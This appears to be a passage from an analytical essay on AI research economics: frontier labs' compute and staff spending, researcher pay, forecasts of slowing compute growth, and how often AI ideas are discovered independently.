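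Company accounts are more reliable, but they give totals rather than individual pay. Anthropic spent $4.8 billion on staff in the first three quarters of 2026, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. In the latest quarter it spent $322,000 on each of about 5,300 employees, or nearly $1.3 million a year. The figure includes taxes and benefits, and almost two-thirds of it is stock. Two years earlier, Anthropic's British staff had cost almost £560,000 each, according to a calculation in City AM's *Anthropic* based on the UK company's accounts.

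These averages cover everyone from researchers to salespeople, so they can't show how much extra the company pays for research ability. They also leave out a lot of stock. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports that Anthropic has granted shares whose cost it won't record until it goes public. By the end of June 2026, staff had earned $2.9 billion of these shares, and the company expects to record another $23.7 billion over an average of about two years.

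### How companies divide their research money

In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, some of them at Epoch AI, broke down the cost of developing GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. They estimated that research staff accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of the cost if their pay included stock, and 19 to 33 per cent if it did not. With stock included, computing hardware accounted for 47 to 64 per cent, and energy for most of the rest.

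They had no payroll data for these projects, so they counted the people credited on each paper, assumed that a typical contributor had spent a fifth of their time on the model, and used a median cost of $330,000 a year. They also assumed that total development compute was 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run.

Epoch AI's later estimate for OpenAI implies a factor of about 10, compared with 2.2 at roughly the middle of the earlier range. Using 10 instead of 2.2 reduces a staff share of 40 per cent to about 13 per cent. That is too low, because the factor of 10 covers all of OpenAI's research, while the staff costs cover only the people who worked on one model.

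The factor of 10 is rough because it depends heavily on GPT-4.5, for which Epoch AI assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 H100s ran for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The lowest values give a cost of about $130 million and the highest about $1.2 billion, which would still be less than a quarter of OpenAI's $5 billion.

Newer accounts allow a more direct comparison of staff and compute costs. Epoch AI took the figures for MiniMax and Z.ai from documents the companies published before going public. For Anthropic, the table combines staff costs reported by TechRadar with Tom's Hardware's estimate of compute costs for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Both Anthropic figures are quarterly averages.

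| Company and period | Research compute | All staff | Staff as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $142 million | $48 million | 25% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $72 million | 28% |
| Anthropic, per quarter, 2026 | at least $2.97 billion | $1.6 billion | at most 35% |

These figures cover all staff, so the share for research staff alone must be lower. But if the $23.7 billion of stock pay that Anthropic has not yet recorded were spread evenly over 2.1 years, it would add about $2.8 billion a quarter, and staff would make up about 60 per cent of the total. That share is probably too high, because it compares future pay with present compute spending, which will also grow. Still, whether Anthropic spends more on compute or on staff depends largely on how we count stock.

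OpenAI's figures are less complete. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reports on leaked audited accounts, which Zitron says the *Financial Times* verified. The accounts show R&D spending of $7.81 billion in 2024 and $19.18 billion in 2025, according to *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (Jacobs). Epoch AI's $5 billion for compute would be 64 per cent of the 2024 figure. In 2025, 55 per cent of R&D spending went to Microsoft, OpenAI's main supplier of compute. The rest went to staff, data and other suppliers in unknown proportions.

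Companies publish little about two other inputs, their spending on data and the compute they use to run AI systems as research assistants. Cunningham and colleagues found no figures for that compute. Anthropic treats its chips as a single pool and doesn't disclose how it divides them between research and customers.

### Why spending can show how much an input matters

These shares are useful because, for a company that spends well, an input's share of spending equals its elasticity.

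Suppose a laboratory spends $70 million on compute and $30 million on staff. One per cent more compute would cost $0.7 million, and 1 per cent more staff $0.3 million. If the laboratory has divided its money well, the last dollar spent on each buys the same amount of research, so the extra compute adds 7/3 times as much research as the extra staff. If 1 per cent more of both adds 1 per cent to research effort, compute contributes 0.7 of that 1 per cent and staff 0.3, the same as their shares of spending.

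Cunningham and colleagues derive the same result for any number of inputs. Let R be research effort, Xᵢ the quantity of an input and pᵢ its price. A company that buys a given amount of research as cheaply as possible chooses its inputs so that

pᵢ = μ × ∂R/∂Xᵢ

where μ is the cost of one more unit of research and ∂R/∂Xᵢ is the extra research from one more unit of the input. Multiplying both sides by Xᵢ gives the spending on that input. When the company divides this by its total spending, μ cancels out:

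Sᵢ = (∂R/∂Xᵢ)Xᵢ / Σⱼ(∂R/∂Xⱼ)Xⱼ

If doubling every input doubles R, the sum in the denominator equals R, leaving the elasticity. Research may well have diminishing returns, but Cunningham and colleagues account for them separately, in the step from research effort to better methods.

If we took the shares in the table at face value, the elasticity of research effort to labour would be about 0.25 to 0.35. In the Cobb–Douglas function, ten times the labour would multiply research effort by only 1.8 to 2.2, compared with 6.3 under Douglas and Verstyuk's much lower weight on compute.

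### When the shares mislead

The calculation assumes that a company can buy as much of each input as it wants at the going price, but Anthropic often can't buy enough chips. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, reports that the company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, so a lack of money didn't cause the shortage.

When a company can't get as much of an input as it wants, another unit is worth more than it costs, and the input's share of spending is lower than its elasticity. In the example above, suppose the laboratory can't get more chips, and another dollar's worth would add 1.5 times as much research as another dollar spent on staff. The contributions of compute and staff are then in the ratio 70 × 1.5 to 30, so the elasticity of compute is 0.78 instead of 0.70.

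The laboratory may instead be short of good researchers. If another dollar spent on them would add three times as much research as another dollar spent on chips, but the laboratory can't find any more to hire, the ratio is 70 to 90 and the elasticity of labour is 0.56. A low share of spending on staff therefore doesn't prove that staff matter little. The share can also understate their importance when a company has to raise its existing researchers' pay to hire new ones, because each new researcher then costs more than their own salary.

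If a laboratory could use its research chips to serve waiting customers, keeping them for research costs it the profit from those customers as well as the price of the chips. A laboratory that still keeps them for research must think the research is worth at least the profit it gives up.

Companies can also be wrong about what they need. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the shares would then reflect what a company believes about its inputs. Those beliefs are still informative, because the company has seen the results of its own experiments. But if Sutskever is right that companies all followed the same recipe, their budgets may reflect a shared mistake.

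Even accurate shares apply only to the current mix of inputs, so they can't show what would happen if research labour grew a thousandfold. Nor can they show whether one researcher is worth a hundred others, because they cover labour as a whole.

### How expensive compute can make people expensive

Suppose a laboratory spends $10 billion a year on research compute, and one person's choices make that compute 2 per cent more productive. Without that person, the laboratory would have to spend $10.2 billion on compute to get the same amount of research, so the person is worth $200 million a year to it.

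The person doesn't need brilliant ideas to achieve this. If the laboratory runs a hundred large experiments a year at $100 million each, recognising two hopeless ones before they start is enough. An engineer could achieve the same 2 per cent gain by raising the share of time the chips do useful work from 30 to 30.6 per cent, since research wastes a lot of computing time on failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs.

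The same person would be worth much less to a laboratory that spends less on compute. In 2025 MiniMax was spending about $190 million a year on research compute, so a 2 per cent gain there would have been worth $3.8 million. High pay can therefore result from high spending on compute, even if good ideas have not become scarcer.

The $10 billion figure is realistic. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). About half of its compute went to R&D in 2025. At the same share, research compute would cost $25 billion in 2026, and a 2 per cent gain would be worth $500 million.

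The 2 per cent is invented, however, and nobody has published a measurement of it. A researcher's value also depends on how much more they add than the next-best candidate. If someone else could make the compute 1.9 per cent more productive, hiring the first person is worth only an extra $10 million a year.

Very high pay for researchers suggests that laboratories don't believe research is pure luck, because if it were, they would do better to spend the money on chips. Such pay is still compatible with a milder version of the compute view, in which compute sets the pace but researchers differ in how well they use it.

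### Other reasons for high pay

The example treats high pay as a reward for judgement and skill. A company that only wanted ideas a person could write down would have little reason to pay for years of their time, since they could explain the ideas in their first week. Anthropic's stock grants usually require four years of service, which suggests that the company expects its staff to remain useful. But long contracts also keep people away from competitors, so this doesn't settle what the company is paying for.

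Keeping a researcher from a rival can be worth a lot by itself. Suppose a researcher's work is worth $200 million to a laboratory, which would also lose $100 million in business if a competitor hired them. The laboratory should be willing to pay up to $300 million, which is $100 million more than the research is worth to it. DeepMind's contracts are the clearest sign of this motive, because the company was reportedly paying people not to work. The length of the restrictions may also show that the researchers' knowledge goes out of date within a year or so, but it could equally be because English courts seldom enforce much longer ones.

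High pay may also be a product of the boom. Anthropic's stock-based pay rose from $286 million in the first half of 2025 to $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026. Some of the increase was due to hiring, but a company with highly valued shares can make enormous offers without spending much cash. If valuations fell, pay would probably fall too, even though the researchers would be just as good.

These explanations are difficult to tell apart using the figures companies publish. A company's own records of which researchers chose which experiments, and how those experiments turned out, would be more useful. If the same people consistently chose better experiments, that would support the explanation based on judgement. If researchers' success didn't last, their pay would look more like the result of luck and competitive bidding.

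### Why a published idea has no price

Whatever the right explanation is, pay is the price of a person's work for one company, not of published ideas, which are free to everyone.

Suppose a university group publishes a method that makes research compute 2 per cent more productive, and five laboratories that each spend $10 billion a year on research compute adopt it. The method is worth $1 billion a year to them in total, but they pay the group nothing, so its share of their spending is zero however useful it is. The link between spending shares and elasticities holds only for inputs that companies buy.

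A secret's value to a company can overstate its importance to the field. A method that gives one laboratory an advantage may be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to it, even if a competitor would have found the same method three months later and the delay would hardly have affected the field. High pay is therefore poor evidence that a single published idea matters, though published ideas being free is no evidence that they are unimportant.

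## What happens to ideas if compute growth slows

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, a pace that can't last forever. Some expect that when this growth slows, ideas will become the main source of progress and each one will be worth more. *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5* predicts a period in which most gains come from better software. Others expect new ideas to come more slowly too, because researchers need compute to find and test them. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* warns that labs would run fewer or smaller experiments, making new methods harder to discover.

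An idea might be worth more if compute growth slows, because laboratories without it would take longer to catch up by using more chips. Suppose a method halves the training compute needed for a given capability. If compute grows fivefold a year, a laboratory without the method can catch up in about five months. If the growth rate halves, so that compute takes two years to grow fivefold, catching up takes about ten months, and the method provides twice the lead.

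But researchers might also find fewer such methods, so both predictions could come true. In an older report, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, expected researchers to turn towards efficiency and specialised systems, but doubted that better hardware and algorithms would fully make up for slower growth in compute.

### Why growth might slow, and when

The total supply of AI compute is still growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. It also finds some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant.

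The leading laboratories' compute has grown faster than the world's total. Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. They can grow this fast because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025. But if their compute grew 3.5-fold a year and the world's grew 2.5-fold, their share would rise from a quarter to the whole in about four years.

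Money is one possible limit. The largest cloud companies were expected to spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the figure for 2027 at over $1 trillion, an increase of at least 40 per cent. If a dollar also buys about 1.6 times as much computation each year, as it did between 2019 and 2024, the total computation bought would grow about 2.3-fold. Announced spending is roughly enough to keep the supply growing at its recent rate for another year, but not enough for fivefold growth.

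After that, companies may struggle to pay. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the capital spending of five of the largest companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, so they would have to borrow or draw on savings. Cunningham and colleagues mention the more distant possibility that AI companies "run out of GDP" because the economy grows too slowly to support their investment. But Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's recent expansion to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

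Building things also takes longer as projects get bigger. Epoch AI's essay on lead times estimates the delays as follows.

| What a laboratory needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data centre | about $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
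| A major upgrade to a chip factory | about $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | about $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Investors will probably want to see what one round of spending earns before they pay for the next, so longer lead times delay each later round. The essay estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. On its 2025 trend, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but these delays would push that to about 2035.

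AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, nearly all of which comes from three companies, so a memory shortage could delay finished chips even if processor factories had spare capacity. Local opposition is another obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

These delays aren't fixed. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since then. Longer lead times have not yet slowed the largest projects.

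Forecasts of when compute growth will slow vary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that compute, data and algorithms could all keep growing exponentially until around 2030, and that experts disagree about what happens afterwards. *Slowdown After 2028* puts the slowdown somewhat earlier. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* projects that a frontier model in 2031 will use only 11 times as much pre-training compute as one in 2028, which is growth of 2.2 times a year, about half the recent rate.

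Growth in training compute could also slow before growth in the supply of chips does. In *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute to longer runs, and considers runs much longer than a year unlikely. If runs stopped getting longer, growth would fall to roughly threefold a year unless laboratories added chips faster.

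Research compute could become scarce even sooner, because laboratories also need chips to serve their customers. *The Epoch Brief* estimates that the number of tokens the world can serve is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold.

### A forecast for slower growth

Whitfill and colleagues tried to work out what a slowdown would do to METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete half the time. Their model has two parts. First, the horizon Y depends on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of the software, A:

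Y = F(A × C)

Second, A improves at a rate that depends on experimental compute, E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how much harder improvements are to find as the easy ones run out. Because β is above zero, software can keep improving by the same percentage each year only if experimental compute keeps growing too.

If β is 1 and experimental compute stops growing while software efficiency is tripling every year, researchers then add the same absolute amount to A each year. Software becomes 2.1 times as efficient after one year and 6.5 times as efficient after five, compared with 243 times after five years at the old rate.

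After an adjustment that Whitfill and colleagues expect to take months, A grows λ/β times as fast as E. This gives

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + λ/β × growth of E)

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1 per cent. If training and experiments each keep the same share of a laboratory's compute, both grow as fast as the total. Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the horizon.

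To turn this into a forecast, Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025, using its early tax filings and Epoch AI's figures. They had to guess which chips OpenAI used, how heavily it used them and what they cost. Compute and the horizon both grew exponentially, at fairly steady and nearly equal rates. For the future, they used OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, as reported by *The Information*, and assumed that chips would keep getting cheaper at the same rate. On these figures, compute growth slows from about 2028.

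AI systems would then reach a one-month horizon in 2033, rather than in 2029 as on the old trend. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay would be seven years. Longer and more reliable horizons would be delayed more because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown.

The delays get longer if extra compute has diminishing returns. Whitfill and colleagues found weak evidence of this in the two model families they tested, where the largest models did slightly worse than a straight-line trend. When they allowed for it, the delay to a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven. The exact dates also depend on the horizon doubling every seven months, and faster doubling would make them all earlier.

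### The assumption that carries the result

The forecast depends most on the assumption that experimental compute is the only input to better methods. Whitfill and colleagues chose it partly because it simplifies the mathematics, and they acknowledge that it rules out a software intelligence explosion. Their tests on model families don't check this assumption, because they only measure how the horizon changes when a developer trains a bigger model with the same methods.

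They also added research labour in a Cobb–Douglas function, with weights of 0.67 for labour and 0.33 for compute from an earlier estimate for OpenAI. If λ/β is 0.95 and staff numbers keep growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

Labour makes little difference, despite having twice the weight of compute, for two reasons. Staff numbers grow much more slowly than compute, and training compute also improves the finished model directly, whatever determines the supply of methods.

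The table below compares this with the opposite case, in which methods depend only on labour and software keeps improving threefold a year. It assumes compute was growing fivefold a year before the slowdown.

| What produces better methods | Fall in horizon growth if compute growth halves | Fall if compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental compute only | 50% | 100% |
| Compute and labour | 44% | 88% |
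| Labour only | 30% | 59% |

Whether new methods require extra compute matters much less if compute growth slows moderately than if it stops. Even if researchers can find new methods without extra compute, halving compute growth cuts the growth of the horizon by nearly a third. With no compute growth at all, progress fades away if new methods require extra compute, but continues at two-fifths of its old rate if they don't.

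The assumption about what new methods depend on also determines whether ideas contribute a larger share of progress when compute growth slows. If methods depend only on labour, halving compute growth raises software's share of the growth in effective compute from 41 to 58 per cent. If they depend only on experimental compute, software progress slows by the same proportion as growth in training compute, so its share doesn't change.

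Much faster growth in research labour could offset the slowdown. With the weights that Whitfill and colleagues used, effective labour would have to grow about 8.4-fold a year, instead of 1.6-fold, to offset a halving of compute growth. Companies couldn't hire people that quickly, but AI systems might supply the labour, which is why Davidson and others at Forethought think software could keep accelerating without more hardware. The 8.4-fold figure is based on a Cobb–Douglas function, and if labour and experiments are stronger complements than that, even this much growth wouldn't be enough.

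*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a period when AI already does the engineering work in AI research. It assumes the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of research compute, so four times the compute doubles the pace. Unlike in Whitfill's model, progress depends on how much compute researchers have, not on how fast it is growing. A halt in compute growth alone would therefore leave the pace unchanged. But the model also assumes that research productivity rises up to tenfold as AI approaches and then passes the best human experts, so progress would speed up. These assumptions are about future systems, so they don't show which model describes AI progress today.

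Laboratories could also change how they divide their compute. Suppose a laboratory's total compute doubles each year, but it tries to keep its final training runs growing fivefold a year. If those runs start at a tenth of the total, they take up more than three-fifths of it two years later, and compute for experiments has grown only 1.3-fold a year on average. Final models would keep improving for a while, but new methods would already be arriving more slowly. By the third year, the training runs would need more compute than the laboratory had.

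### Better models without bigger training runs

Something like a slowdown in the growth of training compute has already happened. In September 2025, Epoch AI pointed out that most of the best models released since GPT-4, which was then two and a half years old, had used less than three times its training compute. Fivefold growth a year would have meant more than fifty times as much. Some developers trained much larger models, which kept the trend for the largest runs going, but those models weren't clearly better. Models still improved a great deal in 2025.

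GPT-5 is the best-known example. Each earlier generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern. But Epoch AI thinks OpenAI very likely used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which it released earlier the same year.

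This was because OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models, the reasoning training described earlier. Larger models were still better. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow used Meta's Llama 3 models to estimate how much GPT-4.5 should have gained from about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, and found that the model did at least as well as expected.

This case shows what happens when final training runs stop growing while experiments continue to grow. OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute nearly doubled in the same year, and Epoch AI thinks the company probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. The case is therefore weaker evidence than it first seems that ideas can take over when training compute stops growing, and it doesn't show what would happen if experiments slowed too.

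Post-training also had unusual room to grow, because it had previously used only about a hundredth as much compute as pre-training. Laboratories could increase it many times over without adding much to the total. Epoch AI cites an estimate that they could scale it tenfold every four months, at which rate it would soon use as much compute as pre-training. Epoch AI therefore expected growth in reasoning training to slow within little more than a year, and GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

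That forecast may have been right. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, said that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 Nvidia chips (PC Gamer, *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, 2026). *Slowdown After 2028* gives about the same number for GPT-4.5. Newer chips each do more computation, but we can't calculate the total without knowing how long the run lasted. OpenAI credits Astra to years of research as well as large investments in pre-training and reinforcement learning, so we can't use Astra to separate the effect of ideas from that of compute either.

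Epoch AI suggests better data as another explanation for the progress in 2025. OpenAI may have used a larger model to write some of GPT-5's training examples, which would have taken compute that isn't counted in GPT-5's own training run.

### Laboratories under export controls

American export controls provide another partial test, since they restricted Chinese companies' access to the best chips while American companies kept buying them. DeepSeek still came close to OpenAI's o1 within months. If a shortage of compute stopped researchers from finding good methods, Chinese laboratories should have fallen steadily further behind. As noted earlier, DeepSeek trained V3, the base for its reasoning model, with about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ according to Epoch AI, or 135 times as much.

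DeepSeek's engineers found good ways to save compute, and export controls gave them a strong reason to look. This suggests that researchers adapt to a shortage. It is weaker evidence that they could maintain progress without more compute, because a laboratory behind the frontier can use methods that others have already tested. OpenAI, for example, had shown that reasoning training worked before DeepSeek released its own version.

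Distillation makes the comparison even harder, because a company that trains on a stronger model's answers benefits from compute that the export controls never restricted. Epoch AI thinks fast software progress makes DeepSeek's catch-up less surprising, especially if there was a lot of distillation, although distillation doesn't explain all of Chinese laboratories' progress.

If compute growth slowed everywhere, nobody would be far enough ahead to provide these benefits. The controls also reduced how much compute Chinese laboratories had, but didn't necessarily stop it from growing, and in Whitfill's model the rate of progress depends on that growth. A laboratory with a tenth of its rival's chips could improve at the same rate if its supply grew as quickly.

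### When part of software progress comes from scaling

Software progress may also slow because part of the measured yearly gain comes from using scale-dependent innovations, such as the transformer, in larger training runs. The curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted imply that the transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows as the transformer's training compute to the power 0.39. By this estimate, if that compute grows fivefold a year, measured efficiency would rise about 1.9-fold a year without any new inventions. If compute growth halves, this gain would fall to 1.4-fold a year, and if compute stops growing, it would disappear.

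Suppose measured software progress is threefold a year, and scaling in this way accounts for a factor of 1.9. New ideas and better data then account for the remaining factor of 1.6. If compute growth halves but new ideas keep arriving at the same rate, software progress falls to 1.6 × 1.4, or about 2.2-fold a year, and effective compute grows about 4.9-fold a year. A forecaster who assumed that software would still improve threefold would expect effective compute to grow 6.7-fold.

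The correction should be much smaller for a rate estimated only from transformers, and the fitted curves come from very small models.

A slowdown would change how valuable different ideas are. A method that halves the compute needed at every scale would be equivalent to twice as many months of compute growth as before, as in the earlier calculation. Researchers would have to wait longer to use, or even test, a method that works only with a hundred times today's compute. Better training data might keep its value, although some of its benefits may also depend on scale.

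Researchers would probably look for methods that suit the compute they have. Epoch AI suspects that large gains at a fixed scale are hard to find, because otherwise somebody would have found them already. But as Cunningham and colleagues point out, laboratories that expect more chips have little reason to look for them. DeepSeek's success under export controls gives some support to their explanation, although its researchers wanted savings that would help in a very large model, and still needed a lot of compute to test them.

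## How often AI ideas are found more than once

When several groups tend to find the same idea at about the same time, the field loses little if one of them misses it. Sociologists have studied this pattern, called multiple discovery, for about a century. For example, Newton and Leibniz developed calculus separately, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent applications for the telephone at almost the same time. In a 1922 paper on whether inventions are inevitable, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 such cases.

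### Merton's claim that multiples are normal

The sociologist Merton (1961), in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, argued that discoveries are normally made by more than one person independently, and that it is the singletons, discoveries that only one person makes, that need explaining. He proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that look like singletons (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*).

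On this view, many discoveries recorded as singletons would have been multiples if people close to the same result hadn't dropped their work when someone else published first. John Hedley Brooke, a historian of science, notes that Merton's evidence included how much scientists worry about priority, since they would have little to fear if nobody else were close.

Merton also pointed to Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unpublished when he died. Other scientists later made them again. This is better evidence than most, because nobody could have copied Cavendish's results or stopped their own work after reading them.

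Merton still believed individuals mattered, because he thought a scientific genius did the work of a considerable number of less talented people. Others would eventually make the same discoveries, in his view, but it would take several of them.

Merton (1963) saw a limit to the argument that multiple discoveries show an idea was inevitable. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, he points out that we usually know who solved a problem but not how many others tried and failed. A discovery that looks inevitable when fifty people are working on the problem may not be inevitable when only five are.

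Many ideas can be missed even when multiple discoveries are common. Suppose many people each have a small, independent chance of finding an idea within ten years, and an average of one person finds each idea. Two or more people will then find about 26 per cent of the ideas, exactly one person will find 37 per cent, and nobody will find the other 37 per cent. About two-fifths of the discoveries will be multiples, so a historian might think that discovery was close to inevitable, even though more than a third of the ideas were still missing.

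### Objections to the lists

*Multiple Discovery* (2026) reports critics' complaints that some discoveries fit the pattern much better than others, and that the pattern doesn't account for singletons, which are discoveries made only once. Anyone listing multiples has to decide when two discoveries are the same, and a generous compiler will count results that only resemble each other. Nobody compiles a matching list of undisputed singletons, because no priority dispute draws attention to them. Merton's claim is also hard to refute, because a true singleton looks exactly like a discovery that others would have made independently if it hadn't already been published.

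Independence is also hard to establish, because people can forget where they came across an idea and later think it was their own. Merton tells how the Nobel laureate Otto Loewi woke in the night with the idea for an experiment that proved nerves send signals chemically. Years later, a former student reminded him that he had reported the basic idea 18 years before that night. If scientists can forget their own ideas, they can presumably also forget reading someone else's.

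### Measuring how often scientists get scooped

A better approach is to take every discovery in a field and count how many have more than one discoverer. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein did this for structural biology, where researchers work out the shapes of proteins. These researchers normally deposit each finished structure in a shared database, which keeps it confidential until publication. The deposits show when two teams had completed closely related work without seeing each other's results.

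Between 1999 and 2017, 2.9 per cent of proteins had more than one independent discoverer, according to Clancy's review, *How common is independent discovery?*. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that the team that came second still got most of the credit, with its papers receiving 21 per cent fewer citations than the first team's.

An older survey gives a similar rate. In 1966, 1.2 per cent of 1,947 academics said someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the risk for a whole project was about 2.5 per cent. But 63 per cent had been beaten to a result at least once in their careers. These figures are compatible, because a scientist who faces a 2.5 per cent risk on each of 40 projects has a 64 per cent chance of being beaten at least once.

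These rates weaken Merton's argument based on scientists' worries about being scooped. Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* reports that researchers put the chance at 27 per cent, when it was really 3 per cent. But the database contains only finished structures, so it leaves out teams that gave up halfway because a competitor had published, which are the cases Merton had in mind.

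Clancy uses the rates to estimate how likely an idea is to stay unpublished if someone abandons it. If the chance that somebody else publishes it stays at 2 to 3 per cent a year, there is a 54 to 67 per cent chance that nobody will have done so after 20 years. He warns that the yearly chance may change over time and that the estimate treats all ideas alike. He concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big, but not for other ideas.

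This distinction matters for AI, where a few ideas have been worth far more than all the others. Protein research may also be a poor guide to AI because biologists can choose from known proteins whose structures nobody has solved, while AI researchers have no list of undiscovered methods.

### AI ideas that two groups found

AI researchers usually post papers online as soon as they finish them, so we can date many discoveries to the day.

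| Idea | First public | Second public | Gap | What the second group knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 20 December 2013 | 16 January 2014 | 27 days | Almost certainly nothing |
| Speculative decoding | 30 November 2022 | 2 February 2023 | 64 days | Reported working independently, but had the same parent company |
| Highway and residual networks | 3 May 2015 | 10 December 2015 | 221 days | Cited the first group's work |
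| Reasoning by reinforcement learning | 12 September 2024 | 20 January 2025 | 130 days | Knew that it worked |

**Variational autoencoders** are the clearest case. These networks learn to turn an image into a short random code and to generate images from such codes. Ordinary training can't pass corrections back through a random draw. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling in Amsterdam solved this by writing the draw as z = μ + σε, where ε is random noise from outside the network. Training can then adjust μ and σ as usual. Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra at DeepMind posted the same solution less than four weeks later, too soon to have done the research, experiments and writing after seeing the first paper. Kingma and Welling described the other work as independent.

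**Speculative decoding** makes a large language model generate text faster. A small model predicts several tokens ahead, and the large one checks them all at once instead of generating them one by one. A rule for rejecting bad predictions preserves the quality. Yaniv Leviathan and two colleagues at Google Research published the method first, followed by a group at DeepMind. Both groups reported that it made models at least twice as fast. The DeepMind group wrote that it had worked independently and that its core idea was the same as Google's.

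That is probably true, but the two groups belonged to the same parent company and could build on a 2018 Google paper about guessing several tokens at once. Both also had very large models that were expensive to run, so they had the same problem to solve. The case shows that people in similar positions find similar things, but it is weaker evidence that a university group would have found the method as soon.

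**Highway and residual networks** are harder to classify. Both let information skip past a layer, which makes very deep networks easier to train. In a highway network, the output of a layer is

y = T(x)·H(x) + (1 − T(x))·x

where H is the layer's usual computation and T is a learned gate that decides how much of it to use. A residual network drops the gate, leaving y = F(x) + x. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who co-wrote the highway paper, regards the residual network as a highway network whose gates are always open.

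Kaiming He and his colleagues at Microsoft called the highway paper concurrent work, but seven months was long enough for them to have learned from it. They also achieved much more with their simpler design. Their 152-layer network won the 2015 ImageNet contest, and they pointed out that highway networks had not yet become more accurate beyond 100 layers. Counting the two designs as a single discovery overlooks the fact that, without the work of He's group, the field would have had a substitute, but one that might have been worse for some time.

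### What o1's announcement gave away

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, announced Kimi k1.5 the same day. Both companies reported results close to those of o1, which OpenAI had announced a little over four months earlier. DeepSeek had shown a preview of its model in November, ten weeks after o1.

OpenAI hadn't published its method, but its announcement revealed a good deal:

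- It said that o1 learned to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning on its own chain of thought.
- It included graphs in which o1's maths scores rose steadily with more training and with more time to think.
- It printed several long examples of o1's reasoning, in which the model tried an approach, noticed a mistake and started again.

OpenAI did not publish o1's training algorithm, the problems used in training, or the method for scoring answers. It also hid o1's full reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

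OpenAI arguably revealed the information that was expensive to obtain. Its rivals now knew which of their own untested proposals were worth running on their chips, and that the gains would continue if they spent more.

Other companies still had to work out the details. Many outsiders guessed that o1 searched through a tree of possible steps, or that OpenAI had trained a second model to grade each step. DeepSeek tried both and reported that neither worked well enough, but that rewarding correct final answers did. In one experiment this raised a model's score on AIME, a difficult school maths competition, from 15.6 to 71 per cent. Moonshot also reported that it needed neither tree search nor a model to grade the steps.

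The two Chinese companies therefore seem to have found the details independently of each other. But neither was independent of OpenAI, so the 130 days measure how long it takes to reproduce a method after a strong hint. Epoch AI points out that if many developers can easily replicate innovations, one laboratory's breakthrough will soon let another catch up. This can happen even if nobody else would have made the breakthrough for years.

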